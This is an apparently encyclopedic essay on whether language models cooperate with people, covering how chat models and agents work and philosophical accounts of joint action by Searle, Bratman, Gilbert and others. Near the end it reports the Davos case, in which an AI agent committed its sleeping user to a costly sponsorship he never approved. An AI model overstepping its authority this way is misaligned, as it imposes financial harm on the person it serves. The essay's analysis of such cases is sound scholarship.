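# Cooperation between people and AI systems: what it requires, and whether language models do it

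## How a chat model replies, and what working together would add

Human-AI cooperation means a person and an AI system acting to advance a goal or interest they share. Researchers in robotics and computer science wrote about it long before chatbots, but much of the discussion now concerns large language models, programs that have learned to continue text from enormous amounts of it. A chat model is a language model its developers have trained further to answer people in conversation. Companies and users call these models collaborators, teammates and thought partners, though at first glance it seems just as accurate to call them systems that answer whatever someone sends them.

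Whether language models cooperate depends heavily on what counts as cooperation, but also on how the models work.

### From a message to a reply

When someone sends a message, the software around the model adds it to the conversation so far and passes the whole text to the model. The model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model itself does not change, and it keeps no memory of the exchange.

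In its guide for developers, OpenAI calls each request to generate text "independent and stateless". To continue the knock-knock joke in the guide's example, the developer sends the earlier lines again as alternating user and assistant messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for the company's model, Claude, and adds that developers can write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves.

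Both companies also offer to store conversations, so that a developer can send only what is new, but the model still works from the stored record. OpenAI bills all the earlier text as input each time, even when the developer only refers to a stored response. A single request also has a maximum size, the context window, so someone has to shorten or summarise a very long conversation before the model can continue it.

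The model therefore does nothing between turns. If a person planning a party stops for an hour to have lunch, the model does not think about the party during that hour.

Here, "agent" means a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, instead of only writing replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the extra software, called scaffolding, that gives an agent a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. The model outputs a command, such as a web search, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats without anyone typing in between, though at each step the model still takes in text and produces text. An agent could write to six venues over lunch and have the prices ready.

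### What training rewards

Developers first pre-train a chat model on billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of text. The base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Anthropic explains that the user's request goes into the "User" turn of a dialogue and the model completes the "Assistant" turn, much as it would write the next line for a character in a story.

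Post-training then changes how that character responds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the replies they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A newer method rewards the model when a program confirms that its result is correct, for instance when a sum is right or code passes its tests.

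Preference training rewards the replies that raters prefer, and a rater who sees one request and two replies may well prefer the full answer to the reply that asks a question back, even if the question would have saved the user an afternoon. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) suspected a problem of this sort in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, because people spend turns of conversation finding out what the other person means, whereas developers train models to act directly on commands. In their tests, training on preferences made models less likely to produce clarifying questions and similar moves. Those models are several generations old, so the result is a reason to examine current models but may not describe them.

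### What models can do in late 2026

Many models now produce a chain of thought, a stretch of written working, before the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that skipped the working answered "sugar cube" and explained why this was clever. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The same ability lets a model add up a budget before it recommends a caterer. The software around the model determines whether the working is kept for the next turn, and OpenAI tells developers who manage the conversation record themselves to send the reasoning back with the rest of it.

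Agents have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

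Models did less well at work that calls for judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

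All of this is solo performance, meaning how well a model does a task alone. It suggests that if a model is a poor partner in planning a party, for example, lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. Still, no program can check whether thirty guests had the right sort of evening, so the planning depends on judgement, where the models are weaker. A person who works very well alone can also be bad at working with others.

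### Four words that are easy to confuse

Coordination means acting in ways that fit together, whether or not the parties share a goal. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the right, even though each only wants to get home.

Compliance means doing what one is told, with no stake in the instruction's purpose. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) includes the everyday request "Please pass the horseradish." A diner can comply by handing over the jar without caring what happens to it.

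Cooperation means acting to advance a goal or interest shared with another party. Two flatmates who want their deposit back are cooperating when one scrubs the kitchen and the other the bathroom, even if they don't speak all morning.

Collaboration is cooperation in which the parties work on the same problem and keep adjusting to each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of a piano duet. The two players must play the same piece and match each other's entrances, tempo and loudness from moment to moment.

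In practice, compliance and cooperation overlap. A cook can follow the head chef's orders and also care a great deal about the dinner. Cooperation requires a stake in the purpose and compliance does not, though the jar of horseradish crosses the table the same way in either case. Clark and Schaefer make a related point about handshakes. When Ann shakes Bob's hand, she does something she can do only as her part of the two of them shaking hands. If Bob is unconscious and she pumps his arm up and down, she is doing something else, even if the movement is similar.

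### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation both know, and know that they both know. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-workers studied how people build it. They started from the idea that saying something does not by itself make it common ground. Suppose Ann says "She's leaving". Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think of the wrong woman, or assume she is leaving her husband when Ann meant her job. If neither notices the misunderstanding, their beliefs diverge from that point on.

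On Clark and Schaefer's account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and his colleagues call this process grounding. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks how much Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", hears the question again and answers "only Friday and Monday". If his partner had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known at once that his question had been misunderstood.

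Evidence that a listener has understood varies in strength. The weakest is that the listener keeps paying attention or starts a relevant next turn. An "uh huh" is somewhat stronger, a paraphrase is stronger again, and word-for-word repetition is the strongest. A chat model's direct answer is a relevant next turn, so the user can see from it how the model interpreted the request, and can object. Even a model that never asks a question therefore takes part in a minimal kind of grounding, though it leaves the checking to the user.

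How much confirmation people need depends on what they are doing, so more checking is not always better. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that speaker and listener rework a description until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Don and Michael arrange to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, a vague reply is enough.

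The length of chat models' replies may be partly due to the medium, as well as to training. Clark and Brennan point out that typing makes it hard to slip in a well-timed "okay", and that in letters and email, where handing over the turn takes effort, people try to do more within each turn. In chat, however, the effort is uneven, because a model can write a page in seconds and the person then has to read it.

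A grounding act is a move that builds or repairs common ground. Shaikh and colleagues studied models' use of three: clarifications, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. In one lesson from their data, a learner of English describes being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" The teacher's question is a clarification because it settles what the learner meant. In a follow-up question, the speaker assumes the meaning is clear and asks for more. Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5, a model from the time of the study, congratulated the learner on a big responsibility. Conversation records are needed to show how often such moves occur in real conversations with newer models.

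### One party, planned twice

Ruth has £600 for a party for thirty people. She asks for a room and gets a list with prices, from which she takes one at £200. She asks for a hot sit-down meal and gets a menu at £12 a head, which makes £360. She asks for live music and gets the names of some local musicians, and the duo she likes charges £150. Every reply is complete and does what she asked. The total is £710, which Ruth discovers when she adds it up. (A good model in late 2026 might well mention the total unasked, since the whole conversation goes in with each request. The example illustrates a way of working and is no forecast of what any product would do.)

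If Ruth has a partner, the partner asks what the party is for before suggesting anything. Ruth says that a colleague called Tom is retiring and that he plays the fiddle. This follow-up question makes the purpose of the evening common ground, so later suggestions can draw on it. When Ruth asks for the hot meal and the music, the partner points out that with the room they come to £710, and asks which matters more. Ruth picks the music, so the partner suggests a cold buffet at £8 a head, which brings the total down to £590. The partner also proposes that Ruth ring the musicians, because one of them knows Tom, while the partner drafts the invitation and works out the quantities of food.

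Then the partner goes back to a decision they had already made. Ruth took the £200 room because it had dining tables for thirty, but a buffet does not need them. A plainer hall at £120 would leave £90 left over instead of £10.

The four new moves are asking about the purpose, warning that two wishes conflict, proposing who does what, and returning to the choice of room. If the model only answers, Ruth has to make these moves herself or they don't get made. Not all of them are grounding acts. Asking about the purpose builds common ground, but reopening the choice of room changes the plan and requires more than understanding what Ruth said. People can also do a lot of grounding with very little collaboration. Clark and Brennan note that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. Repeating the number is the strongest evidence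 of understanding, but it didn't make the operator a collaborator in whatever the caller needed the number for.

Ruth could also have found the overspend, asked for a cheaper menu, rejected it and asked for another. After a dozen messages, this would look quite a lot like teamwork. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, call it weak collaboration, in which the exchange goes back and forth but the person still has to work out what has gone wrong and steer. They distinguish it from one-shot assistance, where the person sends a request and corrects the result afterwards, and from grounded collaboration, where the system helps to reveal assumptions and misunderstandings. They think the practical question is who has to repair the exchange when it goes wrong. Their framework is based on sixteen interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners,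 which are enough to motivate the distinction but cannot show how common each pattern is.

With the names removed, a transcript of Ruth's conversation would fit several kinds of partner. The partner could be a friend of Tom's who wants him to have a good evening. It could be an employee of an events firm whose manual requires staff to ask about the occasion and query any overspend. If the employee cares only about following the manual, that is compliance. The partner could also be a chat model whose training rewarded such questions. A developer could even have written some of the partner's lines, since Anthropic lets developers write the assistant's earlier turns.

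With a chat model, it is also unclear who the partner would be. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a user of an AI assistant interacts with something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. If so, the goal of giving Tom a good party might belong to the character, to the network that produces the character, or to neither.

The printout can also hide cooperation. An old friend who has planned three parties with Ruth might ask her nothing, because they both already know what she likes and what she can spend, and their messages would look like bare requests and answers. How much this matters depends on how cooperation is defined. If it is only a matter of what the parties do, a long enough record of the right moves might settle whether a model cooperates. Many philosophers also require a particular kind of intention on both sides,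 and a record of the conversation is at best indirect evidence of that.

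## What philosophers require of people who act together

A joint action is something that two or more parties do together, as opposed to each doing a part side by side. *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) quotes and discusses two scenes from a 1990 essay by the philosopher John Searle that show the difference. In the first, people are sitting on the grass in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. In the second, the same people make exactly the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, because the choreographer wants the whole company to end up at the shelter. The dancers perform a joint action, while the people running from the rain at most coordinate by not running into one another.

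A film of the two scenes would look the same, so Searle and Ludwig both conclude that the difference lies in what the people intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a possible exception. Many polluters can together cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends, and some philosophers regard this as something they do jointly. Most of the debate leaves out such cases and is about what kind of intentions the dancers have.

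People already make this distinction in ordinary speech. In an example from *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), Alice asks Ben what he is doing this afternoon, and Ben nods towards Celia and says they are going shopping. Ben might well be irritated if Alice took this to mean that he and Celia each had their own plan to shop, because he meant that the two of them intend to go. Philosophers call this a shared intention, and they disagree about what it consists of.

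Searle denies that a group has a mind with intentions of its own, because he thinks society consists only of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason not to explain joint action by the group's intentions. People who take part in a joint action seem to be committed to what they are trying to do together, but someone can belong to a group without being committed to its aim. For example, the United States might fund physics to win the space race, and a graduate student might take the money and do the research while thinking only about a career and a mortgage.

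### Doing one's part

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988 that ordinary intentions and beliefs are enough for people to act together. On their account, a member of a group has the right sort of intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Two neighbours carrying a heavy table upstairs would qualify, because each intends to lift one end, thinks the two of them can manage it, and believes they both think so.

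Searle replied with the example of a graduating class from a business school. The graduates have all read Adam Smith and believe that an invisible hand turns selfishness to everyone's benefit. Each intends to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, and each believes the others intend the same. After the ceremony, each pursues his own interests. The graduates seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but Searle denies that they are acting together. He would agree that they were if they had made a pact to help humanity by each pursuing his own interests.

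The example also raises a problem for any loose definition of cooperation. If cooperating only means acting to advance a goal that others share, the graduates arguably cooperate. Searle thinks they plainly don't, because none of their attitudes are directed at working with one another.

An obvious repair is to require each person to intend to do his part in something they do *together*. Searle objects that this uses the notion it was supposed to explain. But without "together", doing my part can require too little. If my part of our walk is only to move at a certain pace, I can intend to do it and also intend to trip you up.

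### An intention that begins with "we"

Searle concluded that no combination of ordinary intentions and beliefs is enough for people to act together. They also need a special kind of intention, a we-intention, with the form "we are doing this". Each person then has an intention about her own contribution. In Searle's example, Jones stirs while Smith pours, and Jones stirs as her part in their making a hollandaise sauce. If Jones had merely noticed Smith pouring and taken the opportunity to stir, the sauce might have turned out just as well, but they would not have made it together in the relevant sense.

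Searle holds that a we-intention belongs to an individual, and that what a person intends cannot depend on whether she is right about the world. So on his view, someone can have a we-intention with no partner at all. If I think I am helping you push your stalled car, I intend that *we* push it, even if you are just stretching your calves against it, or I am hallucinating and no one is there.

This makes a we-intention a fact about one person, and Searle says little about how two people's we-intentions must fit together. If you intend that we go to the beach this afternoon and I intend that we work in the library, we each have a we-intention, but we don't share one. Even two people who agree to go to the beach may ignore each other's wishes about how to get there.

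Ludwig gives a harder case involving three inmates of separate institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has assigned them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge, alongside partners who must remain unknown. They escape, plant their explosives on the same day without meeting, and destroy the bridge. All three appear to have the intention Searle describes, but they don't destroy the bridge together intentionally, because their intentions match only by coincidence.

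Ludwig also doubts that joining in with others requires a new kind of intention. Suppose you are pushing a car and a passer-by comes to help. You now believe that the two of you are pushing it, you accept the help, and you intend to go on pushing with him. A change in what you intend seems to explain this as well as a change in the kind of intention would. Ludwig does not treat these points as decisive, and accepts that some of them may rest on misreading Searle.

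### Plans that fit together

Michael Bratman tries to build shared intention from ordinary intentions after all, by connecting them much more closely than Tuomela and Miller did. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) uses the example of a walk down Fifth Avenue. You and I are walking together, and a stranger happens to be walking next to us. All three of us keep roughly the same pace and avoid bumping into each other. Each of us may be doing what suits us best given what the others do, and all of this may be obvious to all of us. So coordination and knowledge of it can't explain why you and I are walking together but the stranger isn't walking with us.

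*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) starts from what a plan does for one person. In Bratman's example, he plans to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him a reason to buy a ticket to Boston, rules out a ticket to Paris, and lets him decide later how to get from the airport to her house. It would be irrational to keep the plan but never settle on any means, or to make other plans that conflict with it. If I plan something that *we* do, and my plan also refers to your intentions, the same demands of reason push me to coordinate with you.

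The 2008 paper sets out seven conditions. Most are easiest to understand from a case in which one is missing.

1. Each person intends that they do the thing. The Stranger expects all three of us to reach the next corner, but he does not aim at it, and may even be hoping for a chance to hold us up.
2. Each intends that it happen partly because of the other's intention. Two people could each intend that they go for a walk, and each plan to bring it about by twisting the other's arm. Bratman calls this intending a walk "in the mafia sense".
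3. Each intends that their sub-plans mesh, which means that the plans can all be carried out together. Suppose we both want to go to New York and I know you mean to drive. If I trick you into taking the train, I rely on your intention to go but override your plan for going.
4. Each is disposed to help the other if necessary, at least when the help costs little. Someone without this disposition treats the partner's contribution as a given and merely adds his own to it.
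5. Each person's intention persists only if the other's does. If I would carry on regardless of whether you still wanted to, I could hardly see our doing it as something that depends on both of us.
6. Each responds to the other's intentions and actions in a way that keeps the joint activity on track. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond to each other very closely, but there is no joint aim for their responses to serve.
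7. All of this is common knowledge. If I don't know that you share the intention, I can't sit down with you and plan how to carry it out.

Common knowledge here is close to what Herbert Clark called common ground: the facts are out in the open between the partners.

Meshing requires less than agreement. If you intend to paint our house green all over and I intend to paint it purple all over, our plans don't mesh, because they can't both succeed. If you want cheap paint and I want to buy it from a particular shop, our plans mesh as long as the shop sells cheap paint. Each of us also has to intend that our plans mesh, and it isn't enough if they do so by luck. That intention gives me a reason to talk to you if you change your mind about the colour, instead of just getting on with my half.

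Bratman explains helping in much the same way. If I intend that we travel to Boston, my intention includes your traveling, so if you can't manage your luggage, my plan gives me a reason to carry some of it, whether or not I am kind. He accepts that in some cases any help would be too burdensome, and treats these as weaker examples of intending a joint activity.

Bratman also uses the interdependence of the intentions to answer an objection from David Velleman. I can intend something only if I think it is up to me to settle, but whether we dine together is partly up to you, so it seems I can't intend *that we dine*. Bratman points out that people often intend things that depend on more than themselves. I can intend to work on my tan this afternoon if I can reasonably predict sunshine. Likewise, I can intend that we have dinner if I can count on you to keep your intention as long as I keep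 mine. A partner is not quite like the weather, though, and someone who only predicts what I will do may not be sharing anything with me. Bratman replies that a person whose intention I can rely on still controls it.

### How much of the list is necessary

Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient. If two people meet them all, they share an intention, but there may be other ways to share one. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, which discusses Bratman's 2014 book, Ludwig argues that the conditions would be sufficient even without several of them. People in a desperate situation may intend to do something together with little confidence that it will work or that the others will keep going. If they succeed by way of those intentions, it seems they did it together intentionally. Common knowledge and interdependence make a shared intention more stable, but Ludwig thinks they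 don't belong in the definition.

Other cases count against requiring that people who act together respond to each other, be willing to help each other, or have plans that mesh. Saboteurs may agree to have no contact until the mission is over, so that nobody gives the others away. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, may sing a duet although neither would help if the other faltered. Sue and Jake agree to paint half the house each, but misunderstand each other about where Jake is to start. Their plans do not quite mesh, yet they get the house painted, and it would be pedantic to deny that they painted it together.

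Ludwig does think one part of the list is close to the core of acting together, namely that each person intends the result to come about through the other's intention and through plans that fit together. To show why both halves matter, he describes four people with flats around a courtyard, all rehearsing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three will sing it at six o'clock with the windows open, but not that they know the same about him. Each decides to join in so that they all sing it together. They do, as each intended, but nobody thought of the others as sharing that intention.

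Bratman's conditions are better for recognising joint action than for ruling it out. Two people who meet all seven are clearly acting together. If one condition is missing, whether they are acting together depends on which one and why. The saboteurs still act together because their silence is part of their plan, but the man who twists his friend's arm was never relying on his friend's agreement, so the two are not acting together.

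### Different reasons, and manipulation

None of the seven conditions requires the partners to want the same thing for the same reason. Members of rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Two people can travel to Boston together, one to see a sister and the other to see the harbour. Bratman allows this because, on his account, people coordinate through their intentions and plans. Once both travellers intend the trip, they have to settle on a train and a time, whatever made them want to go. He also considers this an advantage, since it means people with very different values can do things together.

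Some philosophers require more. Christine Korsgaard holds that people who interact must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves too, and Tuomela's later theory requires people who act together to do so for reasons that belong to the group. These requirements fit close friends better than members of a parliament.

Manipulation differs from having a private reason because it can interfere with the partner's own part in the activity. If I throw you into the boot of the car, we both get to Boston, but your intention plays no role. If I trick you onto the train, your intention to travel plays a role, but your plan for doing so does not. In both cases I treat you as something to be moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a motive can also be a problem when it undermines the other participant, for instance when I do something with you to control you better.

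It is unclear how much partners can undermine each other and still act together. Ludwig imagines siblings working on a project, one of whom occasionally spoils the other's contribution in secret to avoid being outshone, but never enough to make the project fail. He thinks they still do it together. He contrasts them with two gangsters in Miami, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows the other's plan and is sure he will win, and their plans mesh perfectly until they meet in a deserted lot. The gangsters do not share an intention to go to New York. Ludwig suggests that partners must be roughly "on the same page" about their roles, but leaves open how much agreement that requires.

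Threats raise a further problem, because a person acting under threat can still have a real intention. In his lecture *Joint Action*, Stephen Butterfill considers people who walk together at gunpoint. They do intend to walk, and the guns sustain that intention. Bratman accepts that some coerced activities are shared and intentional, but he calls an activity cooperative only if it is also free of coercion and deception. He admits that this is partly a stipulation about words. Butterfill finds this unsatisfactory. If philosophers use shared intention to explain both cooperation and people's ability to cooperate, they have no independent way to tell which theory of shared intention is right.

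### A commitment nobody can cancel alone

Margaret Gilbert thinks all these accounts leave out what the partners owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta has the standing to demand an explanation and to rebuke him: "What are you doing? We are nowhere near the bank!" A bystander would have no standing to do either. Gilbert infers that Marta and José owe it to each other to keep walking.

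She explains this by a joint commitment. Two people create one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and this is common knowledge between them. They are then committed to endorsing a goal "as a body", which means that between them they must act as a single person with that goal would. Since they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. If José goes home without Marta's agreement, he is at fault.

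The rule has exceptions, which depend on what the partners understood at the start. Patty runs into Fred and they stroll together on the understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. Someone who becomes unable to go on can also say so, and a decent companion accepts it. José may also be justified in walking off without permission, for instance if morality requires him to be somewhere else. Gilbert claims only that he then fails to do something he owed to Marta.

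Gilbert's account differs most sharply from Bratman's when the partners are insincere. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but each privately plans to cut the walk short, Marta by starting a quarrel halfway and José by complaining about his knee. Gilbert says that getting to the bank is still their collective goal, because they are jointly committed to it. Under Bratman's conditions, they have no shared intention, because neither intends that they get there. Gilbert's theory explains why each could fairly reproach the other, but Bratman's seems better at explaining why they are unlikely to reach the bank.

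Many philosophers think Gilbert's requirements are too strict. A companion who changes her mind about a walk may be rude, but it seems too strong to say that she needs permission to stop. Abraham Roth agrees with Gilbert that partners have commitments to each other, but suggests that each might have the authority to revise their shared plan when circumstances change. Critics also argue that the theory is circular, because exchanging expressions of readiness already looks like something two people do together.

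Bratman argues that joint action doesn't require such obligations. The two Rand admirers could agree on "no obligations" and still sing together. An audience may break into applause without any assurances beforehand. People can also take part in atrocities together, and if one of them claims that another is obliged to continue, Bratman calls the claim "bluff", a term he borrows from Bernard Williams. He thinks partners very often do have obligations, but he traces them to promises, reliance and ordinary morality. A cellist in a string quartet keeps in time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece together, whether or not she owes it to anyone.

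Gilbert replies that the obligations she means are not moral. A robber can have the standing to demand that his partner finish the job, even though he should not make the demand and his partner should not comply. She can also point out that Bratman's partners may drop out whenever they change their minds, which makes their partnership rather fragile. Bratman considers his theory more economical because it introduces no new kind of commitment, but Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions whether it is.

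### Asking people what partners owe

Both sides rely on their intuitions about imagined walks and robberies. In *Normativity in joint action* (2019), Gomez-Lavin and Rachar argued that this had led to a stalemate, and began asking non-philosophers about such cases.

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, gave 326 American adults one of six short stories about two people at a cash machine. In one, they are breaking into the machine when the man holding the bag suddenly leaves. In another, the machine malfunctions and dispenses banknotes, and the two have a joint plan to return the money. Other versions added an explicit promise or described two people who were not acting together. Participants rated from 0 to 6 whether the person who leaves should notify the other and whether he has to seek permission.

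For the robbers, the median rating for giving notice was 5, compared with 0 for the matching pair who were not acting together. For the honest pair it was 2, compared with 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. A promise raised the honest pair's rating to 4. The evidence for an obligation to give notice is therefore strong in the robbery and much weaker in the honest case, although the researchers conclude that people see the obligation in both. They add that a break-in suggests planning and a malfunctioning machine does not, so the planning rather than the crime may explain the difference between the two cases.

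Support for a duty to ask permission was lower, with medians of 2 for the robbers and 0.5 for the honest pair. The robbers' rating was still significantly higher than that of their matching pair, so people may think robbers owe each other some such duty, but the results do not support Gilbert's claim that it applies to joint action in general. *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also did not find this general duty. In a second study of 2024, with 436 people, the obligations did not depend on whether the partners were friends or strangers, although friends seemed more "together".

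These are judgments about what partners owe each other, and they cannot show what makes an action joint. Bratman could accept all of them and attribute them to ordinary morality. But Rachar (2021), in *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention*, sees a difficulty for any theory that builds shared intention out of individual ones. If the shared intention ends as soon as one partner drops her own, it is hard to explain why she should still have to tell the other. A weaker rule than Gilbert's, that partners may leave but should say so, would fit the results quite well.

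### Shared intentionality in human development

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues turned these ideas into a theory of how humans differ from other apes. From the early 2000s they studied how the capacity to act as a "we", which they call shared intentionality, develops in children and how it evolved. They propose that only humans have it and that it arose when individuals came to depend on one another to survive.

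According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, partners on this account each have the goal of acting together, and it is common ground between them that they both do. Each has a role to coordinate with the other's. They attend together to what matters for the goal, though each sees it from a different perspective, and ideally each tells the other things that help with the other's role. Tomasello distinguishes this joint intentionality, between individuals, from the collective intentionality of a whole cultural group, which also involves conventions, norms and institutions that bind people who have never met.

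The account combines ideas from both sides of the philosophical dispute. The goal of acting together resembles Bratman's starting point, while commitment comes from Gilbert. Commitment is useful because a partner may be tempted to drop out, so people often begin with an exchange as short as "Want to?" and "Sure". After that, each is entitled to protest if the other does the job badly or keeps more than a fair share of what they gain.

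Researchers disagree about whether only humans can do this. Many studies comparing humans with other primates have seemed to support Tomasello. Other researchers argue that great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans, may also form joint commitments, attend to things jointly and communicate cooperatively. If they do, it is unclear why apes have not built up anything like human culture.

Bratman's conditions also seem like a lot for a small child to have in mind. He replies that much of their content can be tacit. Someone may consciously intend only "that we do this" and still keep track of what the other person is trying to do, and feel a pang of "oh darn it!" after getting in the way. Philosophers who find even this too demanding have proposed simpler accounts of joint action, some of which do not require partners to have intentions about each other's intentions.

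## Whether a machine can take part in joint action

Philosophers wrote most of these accounts with two people in mind, and a few with toddlers or chimpanzees. Whether an AI system could be a partner depends on which account is right and on what the system is like.

People who study AI systems often treat this question as a choice between tool and teammate. A tool extends what its user does, while a teammate has its own part in a shared task. The organisers of a 2026 workshop, *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, planned to have participants sketch new forms of "human-agent partnership". A passage by Chirag Shah and Lynda Tamine in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, saying that the metaphor of human-AI collaboration "fundamentally misrepresents these interactions" and obscures who is accountable.

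The two camps may mostly agree about the systems themselves. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, accept that AI lacks consciousness and human-like intentions, but they think its influence on a group's decisions is a reason to reconsider what a team member is.

### An illusion of shared activity

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, gives a short argument against AI partners while asking who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. It starts from conditions close to Bratman's:

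1. People who act jointly have we-intentions, are committed to the activity, and have common knowledge of all this.
2. Current AI systems do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments (the kind one can be at fault for breaking), and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge.
3. So a person and a current AI system do not act jointly.

Yao thinks people instead encounter a "functional illusion" of shared activity. An agent splits the user's goal into steps, changes its output after feedback and keeps track of the context over many turns, much as a partner would. Users then trust it as they would a competent partner and check its work less.

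In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

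The agent's plan and Heyneman's clearly did not mesh. But an over-eager human assistant could have made the same mistake, and nobody would conclude that the assistant had never been working with him. The case shows that something like a partnership can go badly wrong. Yao needs the second premise to show that the partnership was an illusion, and supports it only with a reference from 2004, long before chat models. The premise's three claims are also not equally strong.

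Whether a model can have a we-intention depends on what an intention is. Bratman explains intentions largely by the role they play in planning. An AI agent that books a hall for the 14th and then rejects caterers who are busy that day behaves as if it had a plan. If having a plan only requires a state that plays this role, the agent may have one. Searle would disagree. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, quote a passage in which he calls mental states biological phenomena, like digestion and the secretion of bile. They reply that the way living beings are agents may not be the only way to be one. Yao's denial therefore needs support from a theory of mind, which Yao's paper on liability does not provide.

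Searle's view also has an odd consequence, because he allows that someone can have a we-intention with no partner at all. Ruth, planning her party with a chat model, could therefore have the right kind of intention for her part in a joint action, even if the model has none and she is wrong to think it does.

The claim about commitment is more convincing. If Ruth and the model were jointly committed, in Gilbert's sense, to planning the party, the model would have standing to rebuke her for closing the laptop halfway through, which seems absurd. However, this rules out AI partners only if joint action always creates obligations, which Bratman denies.

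Common knowledge is the least clear of the three. Ludwig doesn't think joint action requires it, and a chat at least gives Ruth and the model a record they can both use. The record isn't quite the same for both, because developers can add instructions that Ruth never sees, and the software may shorten the text the model receives in a long conversation. Ruth might assume that the model still has her budget after the software has removed the figure.

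### Mutual recognition

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher of robotics, thinks people cannot work together with robots in the full sense, because a robot only simulates the capacities that working requires. She thinks comparing behaviour is not enough to settle the question. As Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024) summarises the point, what people do together depends on how they do it with each other, even when two sets of actions are functionally similar.

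Simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A simulated addition, for example, gives the right sum. This isn't true of everything, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. If working together is like addition, a good enough simulation of it would be the real thing.

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give a reason to think a machine is more like the storm. In their example, an actor putting on a play with a playwright need not understand every part of the script, because she can leave some of the explaining to the playwright. They call this "epistemic deferment", a term from the philosopher Ben Laurence that also covers a sailor who hauls a rope in a storm without knowing the captain's whole plan. They argue that if the playwright replaces the actor with an AI tool that reads the lines aloud, the tool defers to nobody and has no grasp of a joint aim.

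This rests on the philosopher Sebastian Rödl's requirement of "consciousness of consciousness", which means that each partner must understand his own part and be aware that the other also understands the shared undertaking. Zhang and Varshney add that AI systems aren't conscious, and conclude that no AI system can share an intention. They think a better model of people's minds would not help, because predicting what someone thinks is different from recognising her as a fellow subject.

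This argument does not depend on how capable models are, so improving them would not refute it. But it depends entirely on the claim that AI systems lack consciousness, which Zhang and Varshney state without much argument. A tool that reads out a script is also an easy case for their argument. If someone asks a chat model why it is looking at cheap caterers, it can answer that Ruth has £600. That answer explains the step by the purpose of the whole activity, as the sailor might. Zhang and Varshney would call this a simulation of giving reasons. Their claim that AI-assisted tasks "remain static" is harder to accept, since an agent can change its plan after every result.

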